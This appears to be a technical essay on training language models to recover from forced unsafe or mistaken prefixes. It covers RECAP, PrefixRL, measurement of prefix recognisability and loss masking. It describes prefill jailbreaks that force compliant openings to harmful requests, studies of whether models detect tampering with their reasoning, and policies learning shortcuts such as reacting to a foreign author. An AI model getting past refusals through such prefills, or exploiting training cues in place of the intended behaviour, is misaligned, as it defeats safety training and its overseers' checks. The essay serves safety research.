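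Peng and colleagues prove a lower bound on RECAP's advantage over DAPO that is proportional to β, the weight of prefixed prompts in the evaluation. If nobody inserts prefixes in deployment, β is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any advantage. The transfer to unprefixed jailbreaks is an empirical finding that does not follow from the theorem.

The overcautious prefixes in the main runs rule out the possibility that the model simply learned to refuse after another model's text, but it could still have learned to contradict that text. An evaluator could test for this by giving the trained model a passage from another model that is already on the right course, such as sound reasons for refusing a harmful request. The run with safe prefixes doesn't provide this test because its model never trained on unsafe ones.

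It is also unclear how much the prefixes differed in style from the policies' own outputs. DSLlama-8B, DSQwen-14B and the model that wrote the prefixes all learned to reason from R1, so their styles may be similar. In one of the paper's examples, the unsafe prefix opens with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out". After training, DSQwen-14B opens its own reasoning about looting with the same words, and DSLlama-8B starts a maths problem with "Okay, so I have this problem". If the styles were that close, there was little difference for the policy to pick up on, and a developer whose handwritten prefixes read nothing like the agent's outputs can't assume the same result.

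The unsafe prefixes always came from a model other than the policy, however similar the two models' styles were, so the policy could have succeeded throughout training by recovering whenever it detected text it hadn't written. The experiments didn't include unsafe reasoning in the policy's own style, so it is unknown how much of the trained model's recovery depends on the prefix coming from another model.

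### Correct prefixes from another model

Work on PrefixRL, a method that Setlur and colleagues introduced in January 2026, compares a model's own prefixes with another model's in mathematics. In PrefixRL, the prefix is the opening of a correct solution, and the policy should build on it.

The researchers chose 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed in all of 512 attempts. They kept sampling until the model solved each problem once, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This gave 3,000 prefixed problems, which they mixed with the 1,000 originals. Starting from a prefix, the policy had a realistic chance of solving the problem. Its final accuracy on the original problems was about 45 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, which first trained the model to imitate the correct solutions and then applied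 ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy on a single attempt at the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

Setlur and colleagues then repeated the Llama training with prefixes from a Qwen model. The results were about as good as with Llama's own prefixes, both on the training problems and on new ones. This is evidence against the idea that an unfamiliar style by itself keeps a policy from learning anything it can use elsewhere.

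However, a quarter of the training problems had no prefix, so the policy could practise directly on the case that mattered. When Setlur and colleagues removed those problems, the source of the prefixes did make a difference. With Llama's own prefixes, even training on very long ones eventually improved performance on problems without prefixes. With long Qwen prefixes, this transfer was still weak after 800 updates, though it recovered when training included shorter prefixes. Llama's prefixes also helped Qwen less than Qwen's helped Llama. Setlur and colleagues attribute this partly to Llama being the weaker model, whose solutions are less likely to reveal a useful strategy. And because the original Llama was not a reasoning model, they had first trained it on a public collection of worked reasoning. Its "own" style was therefore recently acquired, and may be closer to Qwen's than their names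 would lead a reader to expect.

Training a model to continue from a prefix can change what it does without one, even though learning to finish other people's solutions would not by itself teach it how to begin. Setlur and colleagues suggest that this happens because reasoning models often backtrack and try again, so a model that starts from an inserted solution may return to roughly the same internal state as when it starts from the bare problem. A reward earned in that state would then change its behaviour in both cases. They support this with an experiment that trained a model on one hard problem while a second problem and its solution stood in the context. When the two problems were related, the model reached 63% on the first (counting success in any of four attempts) and 60% on the second, which it had never trained on. Training on the first problem alone reached only 18% on that problem.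 When the two problems were unrelated, the extra text brought no such gain.

PrefixRL also produced something like recovery, in which the policy learned to abandon an approach that the prefix suggested. For one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, a result about networks, and at first about 90% of the model's continuations used it. During training, the model used it less and less and took up another theorem, which had initially appeared in under 2% of its continuations. Its answers to the problem without a prefix changed in the same way, although it never trained on them. But the prefixes came from an earlier version of the policy, so the example doesn't show whether the same would happen with prefixes in a different style.

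### Why following and overriding may differ

The equal results with Llama and Qwen prefixes are weaker evidence about recovery than they seem, because detecting a change of author does not help a policy finish a proof but may be enough to earn the reward for recovering from an unsafe prefix.

PrefixRL's test is also different, because it measures whether the model succeeds when given only the problem, which is the method's goal. An agent that should not delete backups faces a harder test. It must change course after its own reasoning has already gone wrong, and good performance from a clean start does not guarantee that it can. The jailbreak tests for RECAP don't establish this ability either, because a model can pass them by treating the request as suspect from its first sentence, without having to reverse itself.

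Transfer depends on more than whether the policy should follow or override the prefix. RECAP's safe prefixes and PrefixRL's prefixes were both meant to be followed, but RECAP's transferred far worse, probably because they left less for the policy to decide. After 500 words in favour of refusing, the model only has to refuse, so nearly every rollout earns the reward and the policy learns little, whereas after half of a difficult proof it can still fail in many ways. The weak transfer from very long Qwen prefixes fits this explanation. In the backup example, the forced turns should therefore stop while the agent still has to work out that the directory matters. If they already include the doubt, the agent no longer has to make the decision that the training is supposed to teach.

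Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, trained a model to recover from mistaken prefixes that it had written itself. They took 2,147 maths problems that a small model solved in at least 121 of 128 attempts, and used the opening of one of its rare wrong answers to each as a prefix, cut where the model's chance of still reaching the right result was closest to one half. After training on these prefixes, average accuracy on five benchmarks without any prefix rose from 40.6% to 44.5%, while ordinary training on the same problems reached only 40.7%. The trained model also recovered better from misleading openings. Since the model had written the wrong answers itself, these gains can't have come from recognising another author, so recovery training can work, and transfer to problems without prefixes, when style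 offers no clue.

The same experiment offers some evidence that a model can learn the "contradict the prefix" rule. Every prefix in Kim and colleagues' training set led towards an error, as every prefix in RECAP does. When they gave the trained model the opening of a correct solution, it benefited less than models trained in the ordinary way, because it was more likely to abandon sound reasoning. They call the effect mild, and overall accuracy still rose.

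Some reasoning models reject good openings even without such training. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models could build on correct reasoning from another model, and found that they often failed to recognise it, rejected its answer and switched to a wrong path. This seems to conflict with how easily Peng and colleagues steered untrained models, but the position of the inserted text may explain part of the difference. They replaced the opening of the reasoning, where a model usually restates the task. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, models recovered from distracting text much more often if they kept the first paragraph of their own reasoning, and all but two then recovered more than 83.5% of the time on average. A prefix that begins at the first word of the reasoning may therefore make recovery harder because the model has not stated the problem in its own words, which is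 unrelated to danger or style.

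## Measuring how recognisable a forced prefix is

RECAP's results would be easier to interpret with a measure of how much its prefixes differed from the policies' own writing. Trainers can measure this before training by computing the forced text's probability under the policy, training a classifier to distinguish it from the policy's own text, or prompting the policy to classify whether it wrote the text. These methods can disagree, since a policy may assign a passage a very low probability and still classify it as its own.

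### Likelihood under the policy

A policy gives a probability to every possible next token, so it can score text that someone else wrote as easily as its own. For a forced prefix of n tokens x₁ … xₙ that follows a context c, the mean log-probability per token is

(1/n) Σ log π(xₜ | c, x₁ … xₜ₋₁),

where π is the policy's probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Perplexity is the exponential of the same mean with its sign reversed. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the policy would be choosing from at each step. A mean of −0.6 nats is a perplexity of 1.8, and a mean of −1.9 is a perplexity of 6.7.

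Neither figure means much alone, because the policy's wording is more predictable in some contexts than in others. The trainer also needs to sample turns from the policy in the same context, with the system prompt, chat format and sampling settings used in training, and score them. In the backup example, suppose the policy's own turns average −0.6 nats per token and the developer's clipped sentences average −1.9. Over 100 tokens, the totals are −60 and −190 nats. The gap of 130 nats means the forced wording is roughly 10^56 times less probable than a typical turn from the policy.

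The policy's own turns also vary by chance. If the log-probability of a single token has a standard deviation of 1.2 nats and tokens vary independently, totals over 100 tokens have a standard deviation of 12. The developer's text is then almost eleven standard deviations from the policy's average, and its first ten tokens alone are more than three standard deviations from the average for that length. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the true spread is probably wider. Still, small differences add up in long prefixes. A gap of 0.1 nats per token, too small for a reader to notice in a sentence, adds up to 200 nats over 2,000 tokens, while the standard deviation at that length is about 54.

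A text can also be too predictable. If another model wrote the prefix by always choosing the most probable word, the prefix may have lower perplexity than the policy's own samples and still look unlike them. To detect both cases, G. and Lindsey take a token's surprise, which is its negative log-probability under the policy, and subtract the entropy, which is the average surprise over the policy's possible next tokens at that point. For text sampled from the policy without altering its probabilities, the difference averages zero in any context. For text from another source, the average can be higher or lower.

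The first turn of a multi-turn prefix gives the fairest comparison, because models tend to imitate what is already in the context. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 continued in a formal style after someone inserted a formal, structured reply into a casual conversation. If the trainer samples comparison turns after several forced ones, the policy may already be copying the developer's style, and the gap in style will look smaller than it is.

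G. and Lindsey also found that the extra certainty chat models show on their own text varies with model size and training. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and amounted to 0.1 to 0.4 nats of entropy per token at about 70 billion, so a trial on a small model could understate the mismatch for a large one. In the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo-3, the base version was no more certain on its own text than on other models' text. Supervised fine-tuning created a gap in the assistant's turns, and reinforcement learning later widened it slightly. A prefix that barely stands out at the start of a run may stand out more by the end, which is a reason to repeat the measurement during training.

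### Separating the wording from the danger

A policy that endangers the backups once in 20,000 episodes will give a low probability to any text in which it does so, whatever the style. A prefix's low probability can therefore reflect wording unlike the policy's own, a dangerous action, or both.

One remedy is to score the wording and the actions separately. Suppose the developer's last forced turn also removes write protection from the backup directory, which does no harm yet but makes the deletion possible. The policy gives this command a log-probability 12 nats lower than that of the command it would usually issue at that point, making it about 160,000 times less probable. That is a large gap for a single action, but it is less than a tenth of the 130 nats from the wording and no more than one standard deviation of the chance variation in the policy's own turns.

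The split is not clean, however. The sentence that calls the directory clutter is wording, but it is also part of the danger, and the command carries style in its options and file paths. A paraphrase with equal content gives a better comparison. The policy rewrites the developer's turn in its own words, keeping every fact, the mistaken conclusion and the command, and the trainer scores both versions in the same context. The log-probabilities might look like this:

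| Turn | Wording (100 tokens) | Command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's ordinary turn, harmless command | −60 | −3 | −63 |
| Policy's paraphrase of the dangerous turn | −75 | −15 | −90 |
| Developer's dangerous turn | −190 | −15 | −205 |

The developer's turn is 142 nats less probable than an ordinary one. A paraphrase with the same dangerous content in the policy's own words is 27 nats less probable than an ordinary turn, so the other 115 nats come from the developer's style. Rewriting the prefix in the policy's style could therefore remove most of the mismatch while keeping the dangerous content.

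The two versions should be about equally long, because every extra token lowers the total. Someone also has to check that the paraphrase keeps the mistake, since the policy may correct it while rewording. The trainer can also score harmless turns written by the same developer. If their wording is nearly as improbable as the dangerous turns' wording, the danger contributes little to the gap.

### Training a classifier

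Two texts can have the same mean log-probability and still differ in obvious ways, such as whether they use bullet points. A classifier can learn any regular difference between forced prefixes and the policy's own turns. The trainer fits it on some of each and tests it on the rest. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen forced prefix as more likely to be forced than a randomly chosen policy turn. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Log-probability can replace the classifier's rating, which puts both measures on the same scale.

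The classifier is open to the same confound as the policy. If every forced text is dangerous and every text by the policy is harmless, it can separate them perfectly using words like "delete", and its score won't measure style. Comparing the developer's prefixes with the policy's paraphrases of them avoids this, because their content is the same. The test texts should also come from scenarios that the classifier hasn't seen. When Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared tools for analysing models' written reasoning, they tested every tool on a second dataset unlike the first, because a method can otherwise succeed by learning accidental features of a badly built dataset.

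Their comparison also helps in choosing which classifiers to try. On the unfamiliar data, simple word-frequency methods and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) often did better than a language model given only instructions or a few examples. A word-frequency method also shows which words distinguish the forced text, so the trainer can change them. A probe on the policy's own activations uses the information closest to what the policy itself could use.

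A small test can fail to show that a prefix is recognisable. With 200 test texts, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is about 7 percentage points, so a result of 55% is compatible with guessing. Even a precise result near chance applies only to the classifier tested. A policy trained with rewards over 150,000 rollouts may learn to detect a difference that the classifier missed.

### Asking the model

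Wang and colleagues asked models directly whether they had written the text in their own turns. The inserted text was about everyday preferences, because a model might deny writing something shocking based on its content alone. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games, each in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions that it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

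The researchers then inserted text in favour of the other option in one of three places: in the reasoning before the answer, at the start of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final choice. Once the model had continued, they told it that some of its text might have been inserted and asked it to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. Opus 4.5 said "not me" for 34% of the insertions in its reasoning, 35% of the answer openings and 9% of the earlier replies. It never said "not me" about text that had not been altered.

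Opus 4.5 itself wrote the inserted text for these tests, under instructions to argue for the option it did not prefer. A model can therefore flag its own writing as inserted when that writing appears where the model would not normally have produced it. The Claude models flagged insertions more often after another model had rephrased them, and less often when the writer of the insertions had first seen samples of the tested model's ordinary answers.

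Detection varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 89% of the insertions in its reasoning and 66% of the answer openings, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 flagged almost none.

Detection also depended on how the question was asked. With the most effective version, Opus 4.5 caught 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. For earlier replies, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on inserted and genuine text, so guessing scores 50%) rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason first or had a description of the signs to look for. Detection was lower in every condition when the question didn't mention insertion. A trainer should use the most effective question, because reinforcement learning may draw on an ability that a quick question doesn't reveal.

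Wang and colleagues also had another model sort the reasons Opus 4.5 gave in 2,322 cases where it flagged the text. The figures are percentages of those cases, and one case can include several reasons.

| Reason given | All | Reasoning | Answer opening | Earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual structure | 58.8 | 97.0 | 21.4 | 2.8 |
| Voice unlike its own | 47.7 | 25.3 | 76.6 | 68.5 |
| Claims to experiences or tastes it lacks | 28.3 | 7.7 | 57.2 | 43.5 |
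| Contradiction with the final answer | 20.5 | 15.9 | 11.5 | 50.2 |
| Reply to a different question | 8.4 | 1.6 | 20.3 | 9.8 |
| Corrupted text | 2.0 | 0.1 | 6.8 | 0.0 |

For insertions in the reasoning, the structural complaint was almost always about a visible tag marking the start of the reasoning. Opus rarely writes this tag when answering casual questions, so the 95% detection rate may be due more to the method of insertion than to the wording. But the stated reason may also be wrong. The paper prints untampered answers that begin with the same tag, and if these served as controls, the tag alone cannot explain how Opus distinguished tampered answers from untampered ones.

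For half of the flagged earlier replies, Opus pointed out that the reply contradicted its final answer, a contradiction it had created by returning to its usual preference. A policy that recovers from a forced prefix would create the same kind of evidence. To test whether the prefix itself is recognisable, a trainer should therefore ask the policy at the splice point, before it has written anything.

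Wang and colleagues compared models on identical text by taking 198 conversations from two public datasets and replacing one of the assistant's replies in each with text from another source. The models rated how likely the reply was to have come from a different source than the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.34, which means it usually rated the replacement as less suspicious than the original. Because the surrounding replies came from the datasets and not from the model being tested, the experiment measures whether a model can detect a reply that doesn't fit its surroundings, not whether it can recognise its own writing. A prefix written entirely by one developer has no such break in style before the splice point.

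When the user only asked for more help with the task, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its continuations. A trainer who finds no complaints about foreign text in the rollouts has therefore learned very little about whether the model can recognise the prefix as foreign.

### Missed insertions and misplaced denials

Other results make detection look weaker. In March 2026, Africa, Souly and colleagues, in *Prefill awareness*, described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow, and rarely spontaneous. All four authors also worked on the later paper with Wang, so this was an earlier stage of the same research and not independent evidence. For altered reasoning, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 post by Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues whose title states its conclusion: *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. (CoT, or chain of thought, is a model's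 written reasoning.)

A model may claim text as its own even when the style is obviously different. When Wang and colleagues inserted text in 17th-century pirate dialect, DeepSeek V3 claimed all 2,076 samples as its own. Gemma 3 27B flagged only 1% of texts written in capitals with strings of exclamation marks as not its own. Simple word or character counts would distinguish such texts from these models' usual output, so a model's claim that it wrote a prefix is poor evidence that the prefix is unrecognisable.

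A model can also make the opposite error and disown text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They began each model's answer to a harmful request with a compliant opening, let the model continue, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the opening had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the response 25.3% of the time on average. Qwen3-14B distinguished the two kinds of response best, claiming about 87% of its ordinary responses as intended and 13% of the manipulated ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters distinguished them poorly, and some claimed manipulated responses more often than ordinary ones.

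The rate of disowning three responses in four overstates how well the models detected inserted text, because much of it was a reaction to the harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted harmless text unrelated to the request, the Qwen models claimed it as their own about as often as they claimed their ordinary responses. The Gemma models in this test still distinguished the inserted text from their ordinary responses, at least as well as they did when the text was harmful.

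Nguyen and colleagues also edited six models to remove an internal direction that governs refusal, and the difference between manipulated and ordinary responses almost disappeared. Removing random directions had some effect too, so refusal probably doesn't fully explain the result. The answers also depended on the question. The three larger Qwen models nearly always said no when asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", whether or not anyone had.

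Wang and colleagues found a different pattern when they replaced everyday preferences with 331 questions about ethics and AI misconduct. Opus 4.5 abandoned the position in its inserted reasoning much more often than it had with the preferences, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%. It usually treated the inserted text as a leading question or as its own mistake. The two studies are compatible if a model that objects to a passage tends to say it didn't mean it, without concluding that someone else wrote it. To tell whether a policy disowns a forced prefix because of its style or its danger, a trainer should therefore ask the policy the same question about harmless text in a different style and about dangerous text in the policy's own style.

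Training a policy to report insertions is not a promising alternative to removing the mismatch. Nguyen and colleagues trained nine of their models to answer the question about intent correctly. All of the nine with at least 8 billion parameters improved on a held-out benchmark, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. Most of the nine also became more likely to go along with harmful openings, in one case by 28.6 percentage points.

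### How a model can tell

Nguyen and colleagues took their question about intent from an experiment that Lindsey ran on Anthropic's models in 2025. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind, but forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread". When asked afterwards, the model typically said that the word was an accident. When Lindsey added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations before the forced word, the model accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the representation after the forced word had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, including what it had been about to say.

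G. and Lindsey found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B. They gave it a vague request, such as to think of a food, and began its answer with "Haggis is". In five subject areas where such openings reliably triggered detection, the model put a probability of 56% to 99% on the verdict that someone had started its answer. They then replaced its stored representation of the request with one from a request about haggis. The probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth. This effect did not pass through the internal signal of surprise that influences the model's entropy. The model's stated verdict and its uncertainty about the next token therefore depend on at least partly different mechanisms, so a trainer can't substitute one for the other.

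The haggis openings were taken from the model's own answers to the specific requests. In all eight areas tested, they still made the model less certain about the rest of its answer when they were used on the vague requests. To look natural, a prefix therefore has to fit what the policy might have done at that point, as well as match its style.

The policy computes its internal state from the text, so the same tokens in the same context produce the same state whether the policy generated them or they were forced. If the policy could easily have produced a forced turn in that context, it cannot detect that the turn was forced.

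The reasons models give for their verdicts deserve some caution. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) added representations of concepts to the activations of two large open-weight models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Qwen3-235B answered yes in 54% of usable trials when the injection was at the most favourable layer, but it named the right concept at most 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". When Lederman and Mahowald instead forced an out-of-place word into the reply without changing the activations, neither model ever reported an injected thought. If a model can detect that something is wrong without identifying what, it may be guessing when it attributes an insertion to voice or structure.

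### From a recognisable prefix to a learned shortcut

Newer models have superseded most of those in these studies, so the published detection rates are a poor guide to a current policy. G. and Lindsey's effect grew with model size and further training, which suggests that current models may be more sensitive to foreign text, but a trainer has to measure this in the policy being trained.

Even a very high score would show only that the policy could use the cue, not that it has learned to rely on it. The gains from PrefixRL and RECAP carried over to prompts without a prefix even when another model had written the training prefixes. A low score is more informative, because if neither likelihood nor a well-trained classifier can separate the forced prefixes from the policy's own text with the same dangerous content, the policy has little basis for learning to react to style.

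## Masking the loss on forced tokens

Trainers who use forced prefixes usually mask the loss on them, so that the policy does not learn to write the mistakes it is supposed to recover from. The policy still conditions on the whole prefix, but only the tokens after it enter the loss. Masking does not remove the mismatch in style between the prefix and the policy's own outputs, and may help preserve it.

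The mask contains a 0 or a 1 for each token. The training code runs the complete rollout through the model, computes a loss for each token, and multiplies each loss by its mask value. Tokens in the user's prompt and in tool outputs always get a 0, because the policy did not write them. When there is a forced prefix, the training code also assigns a 0 to the forced tokens in the model's own turns.

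### RECAP's objective

For one prompt and its group of rollouts, Peng and colleagues train the policy to maximise

(1 / Σᵢ nᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ min(rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 0.8, 1.28) Aᵢ),

where i runs over the 16 rollouts and t runs over the tokens of each rollout from a start index t₀ to the end. The terms are:

- the start index t₀, which is 1 for a prompt without a prefix and otherwise the position just after the last forced token. It depends only on the prompt, so all 16 rollouts share the same prefix and the same splice point;
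- the importance ratio rᵢₜ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy of the policy that generated the rollout. It is 1 before the first update on a batch and drifts as the updates change the policy;
- the advantage Aᵢ, rescaled by the group's standard deviation. Every optimised token in a rollout has the same advantage;
- the clipping limits, which stop a token from contributing once its ratio has risen above 1.28 (if the advantage is positive) or fallen below 0.8 (if it is negative);
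- the count nᵢ, which is the number of tokens in rollout i after the splice point.

The mask therefore applies to both the summed loss and the token count it is divided by. Suppose each rollout in a group has 650 forced tokens followed by a 350-token continuation. If the trainer masked the sum but divided by all 1,000 tokens, the group's effect on the update would fall to 35% of what it should be, while groups without a prefix would keep their full effect.

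### What happens without the mask

Suppose the agent in the backup example backs out of the deletion, and its rollout scores above the group's average and so has a positive advantage. Without a mask, that advantage would also apply to the forced tokens, which Zhu and colleagues give as a reason for masking replayed text. The update would make the recovery more probable, but it would also make the forced sentence that describes the backup directory as clutter more probable.

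The gradient is largest on the tokens that the policy was least likely to write. A language model gives every next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The log-probability of token k is its logit zₖ minus log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Its derivative with respect to zₖ is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. With an advantage of 1, the gradient on the logit is therefore 0.999 for a token of probability 0.001, but only 0.1 for a token of probability 0.9.

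Measurements on whole networks agree with this calculation. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that the size of the gradient over all model parameters is roughly proportional to 1 − p. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), the gradient from tokens with a probability below 0.2 was about four times as large as the gradient from all tokens, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as large. A prefix whose style differs from the policy's contains many improbable tokens, so without a mask it could dominate the update.

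The importance ratio does not prevent this. If another model wrote the prefix, its probabilities may not work as the ratio's denominator, because the two models may split text into different tokens. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to failures in reinforcement learning, recommends recomputing the old probabilities under the policy itself. The ratio for forced tokens then starts at 1, as it does for other tokens, so it does not weaken the push. Verma also warns that a well-formed ratio does not make the text on-policy.

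### When the forced tokens cancel out

Rollouts that fail to recover push the forced tokens the other way, and under some conditions the two effects cancel exactly. If all rollouts in a group begin with the same prefix, the contribution of one forced token x to the first update is

Σᵢ wᵢ Aᵢ ∇log π(x | context),

where wᵢ is the weight that the loss gives to tokens in rollout i, and ∇log π is the change in the parameters that would make x more probable. The token and its context are the same in every rollout, so ∇log π is also the same and comes out of the sum. If the weights are equal too, only the sum of the advantages is left. That sum is zero, because each advantage is a reward minus the average reward. For example, if two of eight rollouts recover, the average is 0.25. The two recoveries contribute +0.75 each and the six failures −0.25 each, before any rescaling.

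Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove more generally that when several rollouts share a prefix, GRPO in effect gives the shared tokens the average reward of those rollouts. If the whole group shares the prefix, this is the group's average reward, so the shared tokens have zero advantage. The proof assumes that all tokens in the group have equal weight and that the policy gets one update per batch.

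RECAP meets the first of these conditions. Even without a mask, its forced tokens would have had no net effect on the first update from a batch, as long as that update used complete groups. But several common choices give forced tokens a net effect.

Dividing each rollout's loss by its length, as GRPO's original objective does, can leave a net gradient on the forced tokens. Suppose the prefix has 200 tokens, and two recoveries with advantage 0.75 continue for 400 tokens each while six failures with advantage −0.25 continue for 50. Each forced token then gets 2 × 0.75/600 from the recoveries and −6 × 0.25/250 from the failures, a net −0.0035, so training makes the dangerous prefix less probable. If the recoveries run to 50 tokens and the failures to 400, the net is +0.0035 and training makes the prefix more probable. An agent that recovers by stopping abruptly would therefore also learn to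 write the mistake.

Clipping can stop the terms from cancelling after the first update. The ratio for a forced token is the same in every rollout, so the terms cancel until that ratio leaves the permitted range. An improbable token leaves it easily, since a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.0013 is enough. The terms with positive advantages then drop out, and the remaining ones lower the token's probability again. If the ratio falls below 0.8, the terms with negative advantages drop out instead, and the remaining ones raise the probability. The unmasked tokens therefore work against the rest of training if it is making the dangerous text less probable.

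In a group that mixes prefixed and ordinary rollouts, the updates on the forced tokens don't cancel. Suppose a group of eight has one rollout with a forced prefix, which recovers, and three of the seven ordinary rollouts fail at the task for unrelated reasons. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.625, so the prefixed rollout has an advantage of +0.375. No other rollout contains the forced tokens, so the full advantage goes toward making them more likely.

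PPO, from which GRPO derives, uses a learned value model's prediction of the reward instead of the group average. Suppose the value model predicts a 10% chance of recovery when the true rate is 30%. If the advantage is the final reward minus the prediction, the forced tokens get an average advantage of +0.2, and training reinforces them until the value model improves.

Anyone relying on cancellation would have to check these conditions after every change to the training recipe. A mask removes the forced tokens from the policy's loss regardless of these conditions.

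### Errors in the mask

A faulty mask rarely stops a training run, so trainers have to look for errors. The most direct check is to confirm that the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is exactly zero wherever the model predicts a forced token.

| Error | Effect | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mask shifted by one position | The last forced token enters the loss, or the first token of the continuation drops out | The unmasked tokens, turned back into text, do not match the continuation |
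| Prefix length in words used as a token position | The end of the prefix enters the loss | The unmasked text begins well before the splice point |
| Tokens rebuilt from the text after generation | One token may span the splice point, and the saved probabilities no longer line up | Importance ratios are far from 1 before the first update |
| Loss divided by all tokens | Prefixed rollouts have too little effect | Their updates shrink as prefixes get longer |
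| KL penalty on forced tokens | Training holds the dangerous text near its original probability | Forced positions have a gradient even if all rewards in the group are equal |
| Value loss on forced tokens | Training adjusts shared parameters to predict the reward from the prefix | Forced positions contribute to the value loss |

It is easy to shift the mask by one token because a model's output at each position is its prediction for the next token. The mask has to line up with the predicted tokens, not the input positions. If the first token of the continuation is masked by mistake, the update may miss the choice that mattered, such as whether the agent wrote "Wait" or began the delete command. Counting the unmasked tokens may not reveal the error, because the software may include an extra token at the other end.

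Someone reproducing RECAP could confuse words with tokens, since its default prefix is 500 words. If these make up about 650 tokens, a mask of 500 tokens leaves the last 150 forced tokens in the loss, and those are the ones closest to the harm.

If the prefix ends inside a word, rebuilding the tokens from the joined text can create a token that is partly forced and partly generated. For example, if the forced text ends in "back" and the policy then writes "ups", "backups" may become a single token. Keeping the original token IDs avoids this. Even in a correct run, the ratios may differ slightly from 1, because trainers often use separate software to generate rollouts and to update the policy, and the two do not compute exactly the same probabilities.

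A KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy, usually the model before training. RECAP's objective has no such penalty, but other GRPO recipes do. The penalty does not depend on the advantage, so it does not cancel across the group. In Sullivan and Koller's form, if a dangerous token's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the penalty pushes it back up with a weight of nine times the penalty's coefficient. If a trainer masks only the reward term, the penalty may therefore hinder the policy from unlearning text that it should stop writing.

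Verma describes another error in the training library TRL. If the trainer computes one importance ratio for the whole rollout, the default loss settings combine the single result with the token-by-token mask incorrectly and multiply the advantages by the number of tokens. Longer continuations then get more weight, and TRL gives no error message. Choosing the plain GRPO loss setting avoids the problem.

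### Training on the prefix instead

Some methods deliberately train on forced text so that the policy learns to imitate it. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Prefix-RFT, first released in July 2025. For each maths problem, the policy generates seven ordinary rollouts and an eighth that starts from the opening of a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. The forced tokens get the eighth rollout's advantage, so if the opening helps, the policy becomes more likely to write it.

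The policy assigns low probability to much of R1's text, so training on that text makes the gradient much larger. Over the first 25 updates, the gradient norm averaged 0.44 when Huang and colleagues trained on the whole prefix and 0.23 when they masked it, although only one rollout in eight had a prefix. Their full method therefore trains only on the 20% of prefix tokens where the policy's next-token prediction is most uncertain. The scores below are averages over six maths benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 19.0 before training.

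| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.5 |
| One prefixed rollout in eight, prefix masked | 45.4 |
| One prefixed rollout in eight, whole prefix in the loss | 45.7 |
| One prefixed rollout in eight, most uncertain 20% of the prefix in the loss | 51.8 |
| All eight rollouts from one prefix, prefix masked | 33.8 |

When the loss on the prefixes was masked, they brought no gain over ordinary training, so the improvement came from imitating them. This is a reason to mask dangerous prefixes but not correct demonstrations. Prefix-RFT treats a rollout's success as a sign that its prefix was good. In recovery training, the rollout succeeds because the policy abandons the prefix, so the same rule would reward the dangerous prefix.

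The last row also matters to trainers who mask the loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the low score to the difference between training with prefixes and working without them. Their usual schedule also starts with prefixes that cover about 95% of a solution, and Setlur and colleagues found that very long prefixes from another model transferred poorly. Recovery training should therefore also include ordinary rollouts, as RECAP does.

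The same choice arises in supervised recovery training. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to interrupt an unsafe answer with a special reset token and then write a safe one. The user sees only the text after the reset. In the first stage of training, the model reads part of an unsafe answer and learns to produce the reset token and the safe answer. The loss excludes the unsafe part because including it would make such answers more likely.

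The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the log-probability of the better one relative to the worse one. In some pairs, both answers begin with the same unsafe text, but only the better one then resets. The log-probability of the shared text cancels in the comparison, so this stage needs no mask. Other pairs train the model not to reset in the middle of a safe answer.

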